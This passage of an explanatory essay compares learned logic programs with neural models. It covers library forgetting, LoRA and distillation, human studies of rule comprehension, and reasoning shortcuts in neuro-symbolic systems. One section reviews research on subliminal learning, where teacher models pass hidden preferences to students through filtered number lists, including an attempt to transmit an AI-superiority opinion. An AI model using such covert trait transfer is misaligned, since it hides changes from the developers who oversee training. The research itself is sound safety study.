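s ≥ (1/ε) × (n ln m + (j+1) n ln p + ln(1/δ))
```

Here ε is the error rate that the user will tolerate and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. The first two terms in the brackets add up to the logarithm of the bound. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the three cases compare as follows:

| | Predicates | Clauses needed | Programs, at most | Examples sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original library | 3 | 3 | 19,683 | 129 |
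| Useful predicate added | 4 | 1 | 64 | 72 |
| Useless predicate added | 4 | 3 | 262,144 | 155 |

The useless predicate makes the search about 13 times larger but raises the number of examples needed by only a fifth. The example counts are worst-case guarantees, and ILP systems often need far fewer, so the rows are useful mainly for comparison.

The same formula gives a break-even point. Adding c predicates that shorten the target by k clauses reduces the number of examples if

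```
n ln p > (n − k) ln(p + c)
```

In the example, saving two clauses offsets the addition of up to 23 new predicates, even if 22 of them are useless, while saving one clause offsets the addition of only two. This helps to explain why random play can work, since a library can contain many useless programs if a few others replace most of the target.

### Deciding what to forget

By this reasoning, a learner that saves everything should eventually have too many predicates to search. *Forgetting to Learn Logic Programs* (Cropper, 2019) tested this with a system called Forgetgol. It uses dependent learning, but before each increase in program length it selects which predicates new programs may still use. It never deletes clauses, so if it dropped `connected`, `in_cycle` would still work, but no new clause could use `connected`.

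Forgetgol has two ways to choose which predicates to drop. One removes duplicates by replacing invented predicates with their definitions, then dropping any predicate whose clauses match ones it has already processed. This catches copies that differ only in the names of their helper predicates. It would not catch the edge-first and edge-last definitions of `connected`, which give the same answers but are written differently.

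The other method estimates whether a predicate is worth its cost. If its definition has k clauses and it has probability q of being useful for the next program, the two expected costs are

```
keep:    q × (m(p+1)^(j+1))^(n−k)  +  (1−q) × (m(p+1)^(j+1))^n
forget:  (m × p^(j+1))^n
```

Forgetgol estimates q, the probability that a predicate will help, as the share of existing clauses that use it in their bodies, after adding one to both counts so that the estimate is never zero. It keeps the predicate if doing so gives a smaller expected search size than forgetting it. In the small example, the expected search size is 64q + 262,144(1 − q) with the predicate and 19,683 without it, so Forgetgol keeps the predicate only if q is above 92.5%. This threshold falls as the library grows, to about 0.09% with 10,000 predicates, because one more symbol then enlarges the search by a smaller proportion.

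Cropper ran both methods on up to 20,000 tasks, each with one example, and compared them with a learner that kept everything. On robot tasks like those in the Playgol experiment, keeping everything worked nearly as well as forgetting, and its success rate fell by less than one percentage point after 8,000 tasks. Cropper had expected it to do worse, but found that the learner rarely needed more than two clauses because it could almost always reuse an earlier program. On tasks that involved building Lego structures, the learner that kept everything got substantially worse after 12,000 tasks and solved only about 80% by 20,000.

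Removing duplicates solved every task in both experiments. By 20,000 tasks it was also twice as fast as keeping everything on the robot tasks and three times as fast on the Lego tasks. The cost-based method did no better than keeping everything, because it rarely dropped a predicate. Cropper attributes this to the length of the target program dominating the expected cost. That explanation seems incomplete, because in a library of 10,000 predicates, one that no clause uses has an estimated q of 0.01% or less. This is below the threshold, so the published formula should discard it.

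The experiments therefore support removing duplicates from a large library more than they support predicting which rules will be useful. They cover two artificial domains and one learner, and count a task as solved when the learner finds a program that fits the task's example. Cropper did not measure whether forgetting affects accuracy on new examples. Removing duplicates will not shrink a library in which every program is textually different.

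### Reuse with neural layers

More recently, *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to neural rule learners by training a network on a sequence of related tasks. Some of the network's layers form a shared "knowledge base" that passes from task to task, and each task also gets its own layer. In one sequence, the network learns whether a node has a red neighbour, then whether the shortest path between two nodes has exactly two edges, then whether a node has a red node at that distance, and finally whether it has several such nodes.

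From the second task on, the network learned faster than networks trained on each task alone. The gap was small for arithmetic but clear for trees and graphs. In a block-stacking problem, sharing made no difference on the first three of five tasks but helped on the two hardest, where separate training sometimes failed to find the best strategy. These results show that reuse is possible, although He and colleagues chose the tasks in each sequence to share structure.

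However, the network reuses a set of weights, and He and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot read the learned rules out of this type of network. Its knowledge base also changes with each task, and the error on earlier tasks rose as training continued, a familiar problem in neural networks called catastrophic forgetting. They prevented it by mixing in the data from all previous tasks, which requires keeping that data. A library of clauses does not need this precaution, because learning `in_cycle` does not change the text of `connected`.

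Changing weights did have one advantage. In the tree sequence, the error on the first task had stopped falling, but training on the second task reduced it to zero. A stored clause does not improve this way unless somebody revises it.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

Developers usually reuse an opaque model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing to train its weights on data for the new task. Everything the model can do is then available as a starting point, including skills that nobody could name or define as predicates. This makes fine-tuning much more widely applicable than a library of rules, which helps only if the new task can use the same predicates. But fine-tuning may also change weights that the model's other abilities depend on.

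Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, limits these changes. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction:

```
W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A
```

B and A are thin matrices, r is their rank (the number of columns in B and rows in A), and α sets the size of the correction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning can adjust about 16.8 million weights, while LoRA with rank 1 adjusts 8,192 numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that LoRA often learns new tasks less well than full fine-tuning but forgets less.

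A developer can store a LoRA correction separately and remove it to restore the original model, as with an added set of clauses. But the correction adjusts one particular set of weights, so it has no obvious meaning for a different model, and the developer cannot tell what it will change by reading the numbers in the matrices A and B.

Distillation transfers behaviour between models without copying weights. A "student" model trains to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" model, which may be text the teacher generates or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. Developers use distillation to make smaller models and, according to *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), to pass on reasoning skills.

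The student can learn more than its training data appear to contain. The small network retrained in the previous section wrongly classifies b as connected to itself, because an equation ties its score for (b,b) to its scores for (a,b), (b,c) and (a,c). A student of the same form that learns to match those three scores must make the same error, even though its data never include (b,b). A student with a separate weight for every pair could match the three scores without learning anything about (b,b). Large networks don't follow such a simple equation, but they also use the same weights for many inputs.

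### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported a stranger case in language models, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, for example, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the owl.

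They also gave a theoretical explanation. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions a training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's also moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction, whatever the data are about. They found no transfer between models that started from different weights, which suggested that a shared starting point might be necessary.

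Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later found, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, that it is not strictly necessary but makes a large difference. They varied the starting weights and the order of the original training data in small language models with 160 million parameters. They then counted the students that were more likely to name the target animal than every control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

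| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among these |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer between different models was thus real but usually small, and the strongest cases often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. When the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its numbers, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs from the same model. Their experiments tested preferences for animals, trees and colours, mostly in small models not trained to follow instructions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) summarises the research similarly, stating that transfer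 is most consistent between models with a common origin but that a teacher's answers to a broad range of questions can carry a trait to other models.

The fine-tuning method also matters, though researchers disagreed about how. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues showed that the peak at intermediate ranks came from using the same learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. With about 26,000 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. LoRA is therefore not the cause, although it greatly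 reduces the data needed, and limiting changes to a model does not reliably limit what it inherits.

The effect also depends on the wording around the question. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) as the training. With an empty system prompt, it did so in 12.9%. A developer who tested the student with a different prompt from the one used in training could easily conclude that it had inherited nothing. Asking only for a favourite animal can also miss the trait. Feng and colleagues describe students that gave their own model's name as a one-word answer but mentioned the teacher's animal in replies to everyday questions.

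Complex traits seem harder to transmit by this route. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that a teacher prompted to hold a simple preference passed it on in only one of four models, and that the method failed for the opinion that AI is superior to humans. It also proposes a stronger way to bias the teacher, so these failures reflect the original method rather than a general limit.

Removing suspicious content from the data is a weak defence, because the number lists contain no words about animals to remove. In Tang and colleagues' small models, the frequencies of the numbers alone carried much of the signal. When they replaced each number in a set of lists with a random draw that matched how often the biased teacher used each number, students still acquired 40% to 92% of the original preference. In a second family of models, students acquired only 5% to 36%.

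Adopting a clause avoids this problem because the new program receives the rule itself instead of inferring it from the old program's answers. An ILP learner trained on another program's answers could also end up with a different program, since several programs can fit the same answers. Copying a clause also copies any mistakes in it, but a reader can look for them before adopting it.

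## What people understand and miss when they read learned rules

In the mid-1990s, a large medical project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the learners it tried returned this rule:

```
lower_risk(X) ← has_asthma(X)
```

According to one learned rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than others. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Doctors worked this out when the researchers asked them about the rule at the next project meeting, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017). The doctors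 also thought that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and get help faster.

A hospital that used the rule to decide which patients to send home would have withheld the care that made the rule true. Testing on held-out patients would not have revealed this problem, because those patients had received the same care.

The project's most accurate model was a neural network, which was more accurate than both the rules and logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one dataset the network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but on another the gap was only about 0.02.

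The researchers assumed that the network had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they decided against the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk.

They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight. The model they trusted was a list of numbers, which they could read because each number belonged to a named feature. The asthma case is good evidence for readable models, but not for logic in particular.

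Caruana reports that patients with chest pain or heart disease also had a lower risk of death in the same data, probably for the same reason, but the rule learner returned no rules about them. His group noticed these patterns only about twenty years later, when it trained a model that shows the effect of each feature as a graph. On one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, this model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression.

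The missing rules mattered because the researchers were using the rule-based model to guess what the network had learned, and the network may well have learned more. They would have done no harm if the hospital had used the rule-based model itself.

Caruana also points out that the asthma rule is right for some purposes. An insurer predicting how many patients will survive should use it, because those patients will receive the usual care. The doctors had to know how the hospital would use the predictions, as well as whether the rule fitted the data.

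### Applying, describing and finding fault

Understanding a rule can mean being able to apply it to a new case, describe what it means, or notice that it is wrong. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. To apply the two-edge program for connectedness, a person follows the edges from a to b and from b to c, and concludes connected(a,c). To describe the program, the person has to see that it covers every destination within two steps. To find its fault, the person also has to know that longer paths should count, and think to check for them.

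Most trials of learned logic programs have measured the first ability. Muggleton and colleagues, who tested Michie's ultra-strong criterion, define the comprehensibility of a program as people's average accuracy when they use it to classify new cases after studying it briefly. This program is a variation on the sample test in their paper:

```
mother(ann,bob)
father(bob,carl)
p1(X,Y) ← mother(X,Y)
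p1(X,Y) ← father(X,Y)
p(X,Y) ← p1(X,Z), p1(Z,Y)
```

A reader asked whether `p(ann,carl)` is true can fill in `Z = bob` and answer "yes" without realising that `p` means "grandparent". They could also answer correctly if `p` were supposed to mean "ancestor" and the program were wrong.

### Reading rules and working them out

To test whether learned rules teach people more than the data alone, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a problem in an invented chemistry. Their participants were 43 cognitive science students with a good background in Prolog and logic.

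A group of 22 students first studied labelled examples. Thirteen tried to write down the rule, and only one succeeded. The other 12 often wrote rules that were too specific or too general. The group then answered seven questions about new cases, read the four rules that Metagol had learned, and answered seven similar questions. The mean score, excluding the student who had found the rule, rose from 1.76 to 5.24 out of 7.

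Practice might explain some of this gain, but probably not most of it. The remaining 21 students went straight to the rules after an unrelated task and scored 4.33 on average, which was not significantly different from 5.24. The low starting mean of 1.76 suggests that many students left questions unanswered, partly because they gave up. Five of the seven questions asked whether a relation held between two objects, so guessing would have earned about 2.5 points.

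The result supports the fairly narrow claim that people who already know Prolog can apply a few short rules they could not have found themselves. The rules were correct, and nobody asked the students to look for faults. The trial is also little help in choosing between rules and a neural network, because someone who only wants answers about new cases can get them from either without learning anything.

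*Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) reports two experiments, with 40 and 220 participants, in which people inferred abstract rules and applied them. Unlike the students with the chemistry problem, they generally succeeded, but they did much worse when the rules were complex. Their wrong answers were often similar. If people also misread learned rules in similar ways, a second reader would be more likely to miss the first reader's mistakes. The experiments did not test this, since the participants had no written rules to read.

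### Names and invented predicates

In another experiment, Muggleton and colleagues varied the names in programs and tested whether an invented predicate makes them easier to follow. The 78 participants, all cognitive science students, had taken at least one course in Prolog. Each student read definitions of grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor, with the defined relation always called `p`. Some students saw the familiar predicates `mother` and `father`, while others saw `q1` and `q2`. Half of each student's programs used an extra predicate `p1`, which meant "parent".

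Familiar names made the programs easier to understand. Students who could name `p` correctly also answered more questions correctly, although this may be because understanding the program made both tasks easier. Telling students to think of a name before answering did not help.

The invented predicate made less difference than its effect on the length of the programs might suggest. Without `p1`, the definition of great-grandparent needs eight clauses, one for each combination of mothers and fathers over three generations. With `p1`, three clauses are enough:

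```
p(X,Y) ← p1(X,Z), p1(Z,W), p1(W,Y)
p1(X,Y) ← mother(X,Y)
p1(X,Y) ← father(X,Y)
```

Even for this relation, Muggleton and colleagues found only weak evidence of a benefit (p = 0.09), and only among students who saw `q1` and `q2` and answered the questions before naming the program. An invented predicate can therefore make a program much shorter without making it much easier to read.

Students scored lowest on `ancestor`, and only 32 of the 78 named it correctly. It is recursive, and its standard definition has the same form as the correct program for connectedness, with "parent" in place of "edge". The two-edge program is wrong but avoids recursion, so people may well find it easier to read than the correct one.

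Wrong names for `ancestor` were typically too general, such as "related". Such a name can hide a fault. In the earlier example, the invented predicate `pred1` stood for a path of two edges, and one clause made X connected to Y whenever `pred1(X,Y)` held. If a user renames `pred1` to `path`, that clause looks right, since two nodes are connected if there is a path between them, but the definition of `path` still finds only paths of two edges. If the same user later acts as the oracle in a debugging session, the name may also lead them to judge `pred1` by the usual meaning of "path".

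Muggleton and colleagues suggest that when a reader takes a long time to name a predicate, the system could list pairs for which the predicate is true. If a graph had a path of three edges, the list for `pred1` would lack the pair of nodes at the two ends of that path. A reader who expected a path predicate might notice that the pair was missing, although a missing pair is harder to notice than a wrong one.

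How rules fit together also affects how well people can describe them. Muggleton and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) that compared independent if-then rules with a list in which each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed. People described a class three times as accurately with the independent rules. This result favours logic programs without negation, because their clauses are independent in the same sense.

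### Explanations that make people worse

Reading correct rules can also reduce people's performance. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players took turns claiming nine territories across three islands, and won by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The game had to be disguised because many people already play noughts and crosses well. Three earlier trials with the ordinary game had shown no consistent effect.

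An ILP system learned separate rules for positions that a player could win in one, two or three moves. With its helper predicate written out, the rule for two moves is:

```
win_2(A,B) ← move(A,B), number_of_pairs(B,x,2), number_of_pairs(B,o,0)
```

A and B are the positions before and after the move, x is the player and o is the opponent. A pair means two marks in a line whose third square is empty. In English, the player should make a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. The opponent can then block only one of the two pairs.

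Participants took a test of 15 positions, trained on nine more and took a second test. During training, everyone was told which of two moves was correct. One group also received explanations in words and pictures, which Ai and colleagues prepared from the learned rules. The main analysis covered 58 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Ai and colleagues chose them from a group of 90 because their first scores were close to average, and split them equally between the two groups.

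| Positions | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| Win in one move | no significant benefit |
| Win in two moves | better than learning without explanations (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | performance fell after the explanations (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues conclude that people who were given explanations of the three-move rule did worse than people who learned it alone. A second sample, of students, showed no significant effects, but the analysis included only nine of them, two of whom had learned without explanations.

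### The cognitive window

To account for these results, Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation helps only if it falls within a "cognitive window", which has two bounds. One limits how large a set of rules people can learn. They treat learning as a search through possible programs, much like Metagol's, and count the programs with the formula given earlier. With their four metarules, two predicates and at most two conditions in a clause, there are 32ⁿ possible programs of n clauses. They estimated from participants' written descriptions of their strategies that the Mechanical Turk workers could manage two clauses, or 1,024 possible programs, and the students four, or about a million. The rule for winning in three moves has seven clauses when written out, which gives about 34 billion. Ai and colleagues predict that rules beyond the bound do harm because people learn only part of them.

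The other bound concerns the effort of applying a rule. Ai and colleagues estimate this effort by adding up the symbols in everything a person has to evaluate. The total for finding one legal move on a board of nine squares is 34. An explanation should help only if using it takes less effort than working from the basic rules of the game. The one-move rule doesn't meet this condition, since players would look for a winning move anyway. The two-move rule does, because counting pairs is easier than thinking through the opponent's replies.

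The idea is plausible, but the evidence for the bound on size is weak. Ai and colleagues estimated the bound from the same experiment they used to test it, and the longest rule also applied to the hardest positions. The exact limits of two and four clauses should not be applied to other tasks. The harmful result still matters to the argument for readable rules, because participants received explanations in plain English with pictures. *ILP turns 20* describes translating a logic program into sentences as usually straightforward, but good sentences did not make the three-move rule useful to these players.

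The written answers also show the difference between applying a strategy and describing it. No participant gave a good description of how to win in three moves, but of the 19 moves that students who had received explanations described in these positions, 14 were correct. The same group gave nine good descriptions of how to win in two moves, but two of those were for moves that were wrong.

In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) then studied whether the order of lessons matters. Using a balance to compare weights, participants learned to merge two sorted rows of fruit into one and to sort a jumbled row. Merging is a step in merge sort, an efficient sorting method. The analysis included the 79 of 124 Mechanical Turk workers whose scores on a reasoning test were close to average.

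People who learned merging first were significantly better at sorting. Learning the smaller concept thus helped them learn the larger one, much as a library predicate can help an ILP system. Explanations based on learned rules for merging had no significant effect on merging or sorting scores, but with about 20 people in each group, the trial could have been too small to detect a modest benefit from them.

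The explanations may have led people who learned merging first to use merge sort less. The group with explanations used something like merge sort in 2.5% of its final answers, compared with 10% for the group without them, and moved towards quick sort, another efficient method. Ai and colleagues consider this change of strategy beneficial, but it is weak evidence that people had absorbed the merging rules they read.

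### Seeing how a model works and missing its mistakes

None of these trials asked people to catch a model's errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied this, although its model was a linear formula rather than a logic program. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the model's help.

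The formula multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and added up the results. Each participant got a version with two or eight features and saw either the formula or only its output. They all saw the same apartments, and the versions nearly always made the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it set far too high a price for the researchers' made-up test apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Anyone who saw the formula could see the large weight on bathrooms.

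In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature formula best predicted the model's output. But for ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version, even though following the model would have improved their estimates. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, gave the same results.

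Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the formula gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked what was odd about the apartment. Their later experiments support this. When participants estimated every price before hearing about the model, those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. Among participants who read a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

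These findings seem to conflict with the pneumonia case, where people noticed a mistake because they could read the model. One likely reason is that the tasks differed. The medical researchers looked at the asthma rule by itself and asked whether it made sense, while the apartment participants were estimating a series of prices and nobody asked them to review the formula. The medical researchers could also consult doctors, whereas the participants were members of the public.

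A user who sees a learned program's conclusions one at a time, each with a proof tree, is closer to the position of the apartment participants. The tree adds reading and may distract the user from what is unusual about the case. No trial described here tested this with proof trees, but a cautious designer could borrow the remedies that worked for apartments by having users answer before they see the program's answer and by pointing out cases that are unlike the training examples.

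### Checks that need no reader

The trials support reasonably well the claim that people can understand learned rules that are short and use familiar names, especially if the readers know some logic. They do not support the broader claim that people will notice an error because the rules are readable. The asthma case shows that people can notice one when the rule has a single condition and those with the right knowledge examine it directly. They are probably much less likely to notice one in a long recursive program with invented predicates.

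Automated tests work even if nobody has read the rules. The transitivity check, for example, reports violation(a,c,d) for the two-edge program. But someone has to choose the property and write it down, which could limit the method to specialists. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) gives some reason to think others could use it too. In its user study, people with no training in logic used an interface to write formal queries about an agent's behaviour over time, and received videos of matching behaviour. Most found it manageable after some exploration, although some struggled with constraints and with the syntax for relations between agents. However, they only had to ask about behaviour, which is easier than deciding what the behaviour should be.

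The pneumonia researchers could have run a similar check on their neural network. If a doctor had specified that a history of asthma should never lower a patient's predicted risk, a computer could have compared the network's predictions for each patient with and without asthma, leaving the rest of the record unchanged. Repeating this for every yes-or-no feature would have produced a list of those that lowered the predicted risk, for the doctors to review. The list would probably have included chest pain and heart disease if the network had learned those patterns, which the rule learner had not.

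Such a check could still miss a pattern that depends on a combination of features, such as asthma lowering the risk only for younger patients. The 46 features form 1,035 pairs and many more combinations of three. A computer can test them all, but the doctors would have to decide which results were medically wrong.

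## What the written rules leave out

The rules for connectedness work on facts that somebody has already written down, such as edge(a,b). Many tasks start from photographs, sound or ordinary text, which must be turned into facts before any rule can apply. A neural network usually does this, so a program with readable rules can still depend on an opaque component.

### Neural predicates

A neural predicate is one whose truth a neural network decides. DeepProbLog, a logic programming language that Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, combines such predicates with ordinary clauses. Its standard demonstration adds two handwritten digits:

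```
sum(X,Y,S) ← digit(X,A), digit(Y,B), S = A + B
```

Here X and Y are images. Anyone can check the addition, but `digit` has no clauses to read. A network looks at an image and gives each digit from 0 to 9 a probability, and whatever makes it prefer 3 to 5 is in its weights. The program then adds up the probabilities of all the readings that give the same sum:

```
P(S = s) = Σ P(X shows a) × P(Y shows b)   over all a, b with a + b = s
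```

Suppose the network reads X as a 3 with probability 0.9 and a 5 with probability 0.1, and Y as a 4 with probability 0.8 and a 2 with probability 0.2. The sum 7 then has probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A proof tree for this answer ends at digit(X,3) and digit(Y,4). If either reading is wrong, the tree contains the wrong digit but not the marks in the image that caused the mistake.

Some systems use the rule only during training. The semantic loss, for example, penalizes the network when its predicted digits and sum disagree. After training, the network predicts both directly, without applying the rule. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that its answers can then break the rule on new inputs.

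### Right answers from wrong meanings

Developers usually label only the final answers, because labelling every digit or object costs more. In the example above, a label of 7 rewards the network whether it reads the images as 3 and 4 or as 5 and 2. This allows a reasoning shortcut, in which the system gives the right answers by assigning the wrong meanings to its predicates. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a solution that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not recover the intended concepts.

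Suppose that the training data contain only two sums, a handwritten 4 and 5 labelled 9, and a handwritten 3 and 2 labelled 5. These two readings both fit:

| Handwritten digit | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reading | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Shortcut | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

With the shortcut, the program computes 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, so it gets both totals right. But given a handwritten 4 and 2 to add, it outputs 7 instead of 6. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 readings fit the data, and only one is correct.

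Two more examples would rule out all 59 wrong readings. If a pair of handwritten 5s is labelled 10, the network must read 5 correctly, and then also 4, because a 4 and a 5 are labelled 9. If a 5 and a 3 are labelled 8, it must read 3 correctly, and then also 2, because a 2 and a 3 are labelled 5.

The same thing can happen when the rules concern traffic:

```
stop(X) ← red_light(X)
stop(X) ← pedestrian(X)
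```

A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light still makes the car stop whenever it should. More data of the same kind would not correct the error, because the car must stop in either case. But if someone reused the network in an ambulance, with a rule that allows it to proceed in an emergency when there is no pedestrian on the road, the ambulance would drive on with people in front of it. Copying the clauses correctly does not prevent this, because `pedestrian` never had the meaning its name suggests.

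A person acting as the debugger's oracle could detect the fault in a single case by seeing that the picture contains no red light. However, people normally start a debugger after a wrong answer, and here the answers are right.

### How often shortcuts occur

In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of system on digit addition, using every possible combination of digits. They kept training new models until they had 30 of each kind that fitted the labels almost perfectly, then counted those with a shortcut:

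| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two digits | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Parity of three bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either task, each input read separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. In the first two rows, the network processed all the inputs together, so it could swap the two digits or read every pair that adds up to 9 as 4 and 5. Reading each image separately prevents this. If one shared network reads every image and the data include each digit paired with itself, the sums determine all ten digits.

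Whether separate reading works depends on the rule and the data. If the task is to decide whether two bits differ, a network can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still answer correctly every time. Marconato and colleagues also trained models on only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. All the models read the images separately but still learned the wrong digits. The table gives their F1 scores for recognising individual digits. An F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect model scores 100.

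| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Digit labels as well | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Digit labels and a reward for using all digits | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| The same, plus reconstructing the image | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

With sums only, the scores for the sums were 85.1, 99.3 and 98.1, but the models recognised almost no digits correctly. Someone who tested only the sums would have had little reason to suspect this.

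On real driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 for actions and 39.4 for concepts. Labelling the concepts raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. Some labels were poor, particularly the ones needed to decide on a left turn.

### Remedies for shortcuts

A developer can also train on another task that uses the same concepts. In the 2023 experiments, the digit score was almost zero after training on sums alone, but between 98.3 and 99.8 after training on sums and products together. The choice of examples still matters. In the small case above, adding product labels of 20 and 6 would reduce the 60 readings to four, not to the single intended reading, as the 2025 overview claims. For example, reading every 4 as 5 and every 5 as 4 changes neither the sum nor the product.

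A developer can also look for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) uses a constraint solver to look for any other assignment of meanings that satisfies the rules. The paper shows that swapping two meanings and checking whether a rule breaks can miss shortcuts. Suppose that three images should read 0, 1 and 2, and the only rule is that each is one more than the last, counting 0 as the number after 2. Every swap breaks the rule, but the readings 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 both satisfy it.

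Takemura and colleagues applied the solver to eight benchmark tasks. Even when it required every output to have a different meaning, six tasks had shortcuts, and the two driving tasks had at least 10,000 each. These figures come from small sets of constraints, and for the driving tasks from a few synthetic examples, so full training data might rule out many of the shortcuts.

They then repaired the tasks by specifying the meaning of one output at a time. Specifying one was enough for most of the digit tasks. One driving task needed all 21 of its outputs specified by hand, and the other still had shortcuts when the repair stopped.

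Prototype methods need fewer labels because they give the network only a few labelled examples of each concept and make it classify new inputs by their similarity to these. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports very good results with minimal labelling, and proves that the method greatly reduces the number of shortcuts if the examples of each concept form clusters. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) objects that developers still have to design a new training penalty for each task. According to the 2025 overview, none of the four remedies tried on the driving scenes, including prototypes and full concept labels, has removed every shortcut.

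Other recent work changes how training uses the rules. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, encode the rules and constraints in a single matrix and find that how a system connects its logic to its network strongly affects whether it takes shortcuts. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) adds general knowledge about how the concepts relate. This helps only when that knowledge resolves an ambiguity the labels leave.

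If no remedy is practical, a system can at least flag the concepts it may have learned incorrectly. A method called bears trains five to ten networks to fit the labels while encouraging them to interpret the concepts differently. If one network detects a pedestrian where another detects a red light, their average is uncertain and a user knows to distrust both concepts. The networks agree on a concept such as a green light if the labels allow only one interpretation of it.

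All of this assumes that the rules are correct and known in advance. A system that has to learn its rules as well has more ways to go wrong. It could read every digit d as 9 − d and learn this rule:

```
sum(X,Y,S) ← digit(X,A), digit(Y,B), S = 18 - A - B
```

It would then add every pair correctly, and no set of sums could reveal the mistake. The strange rule would at least make a reader suspicious. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied networks that learn both the concepts and how to derive answers from them. They found that even combining several remedies often failed to ensure that the networks learned both correctly.

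### Missing predicates

Correctly grounded predicates can still be the wrong ones for the task. The pneumonia learner in the previous section had no predicate for the treatment that patients would receive, and it returned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The invented figures below show how such a rule can be true of the data when asthma actually makes patients worse off:

| Deaths | Asthma | No asthma |
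|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 9 of 180 (5%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) |
| Ordinary care | 4 of 20 (20%) | 108 of 720 (15%) |
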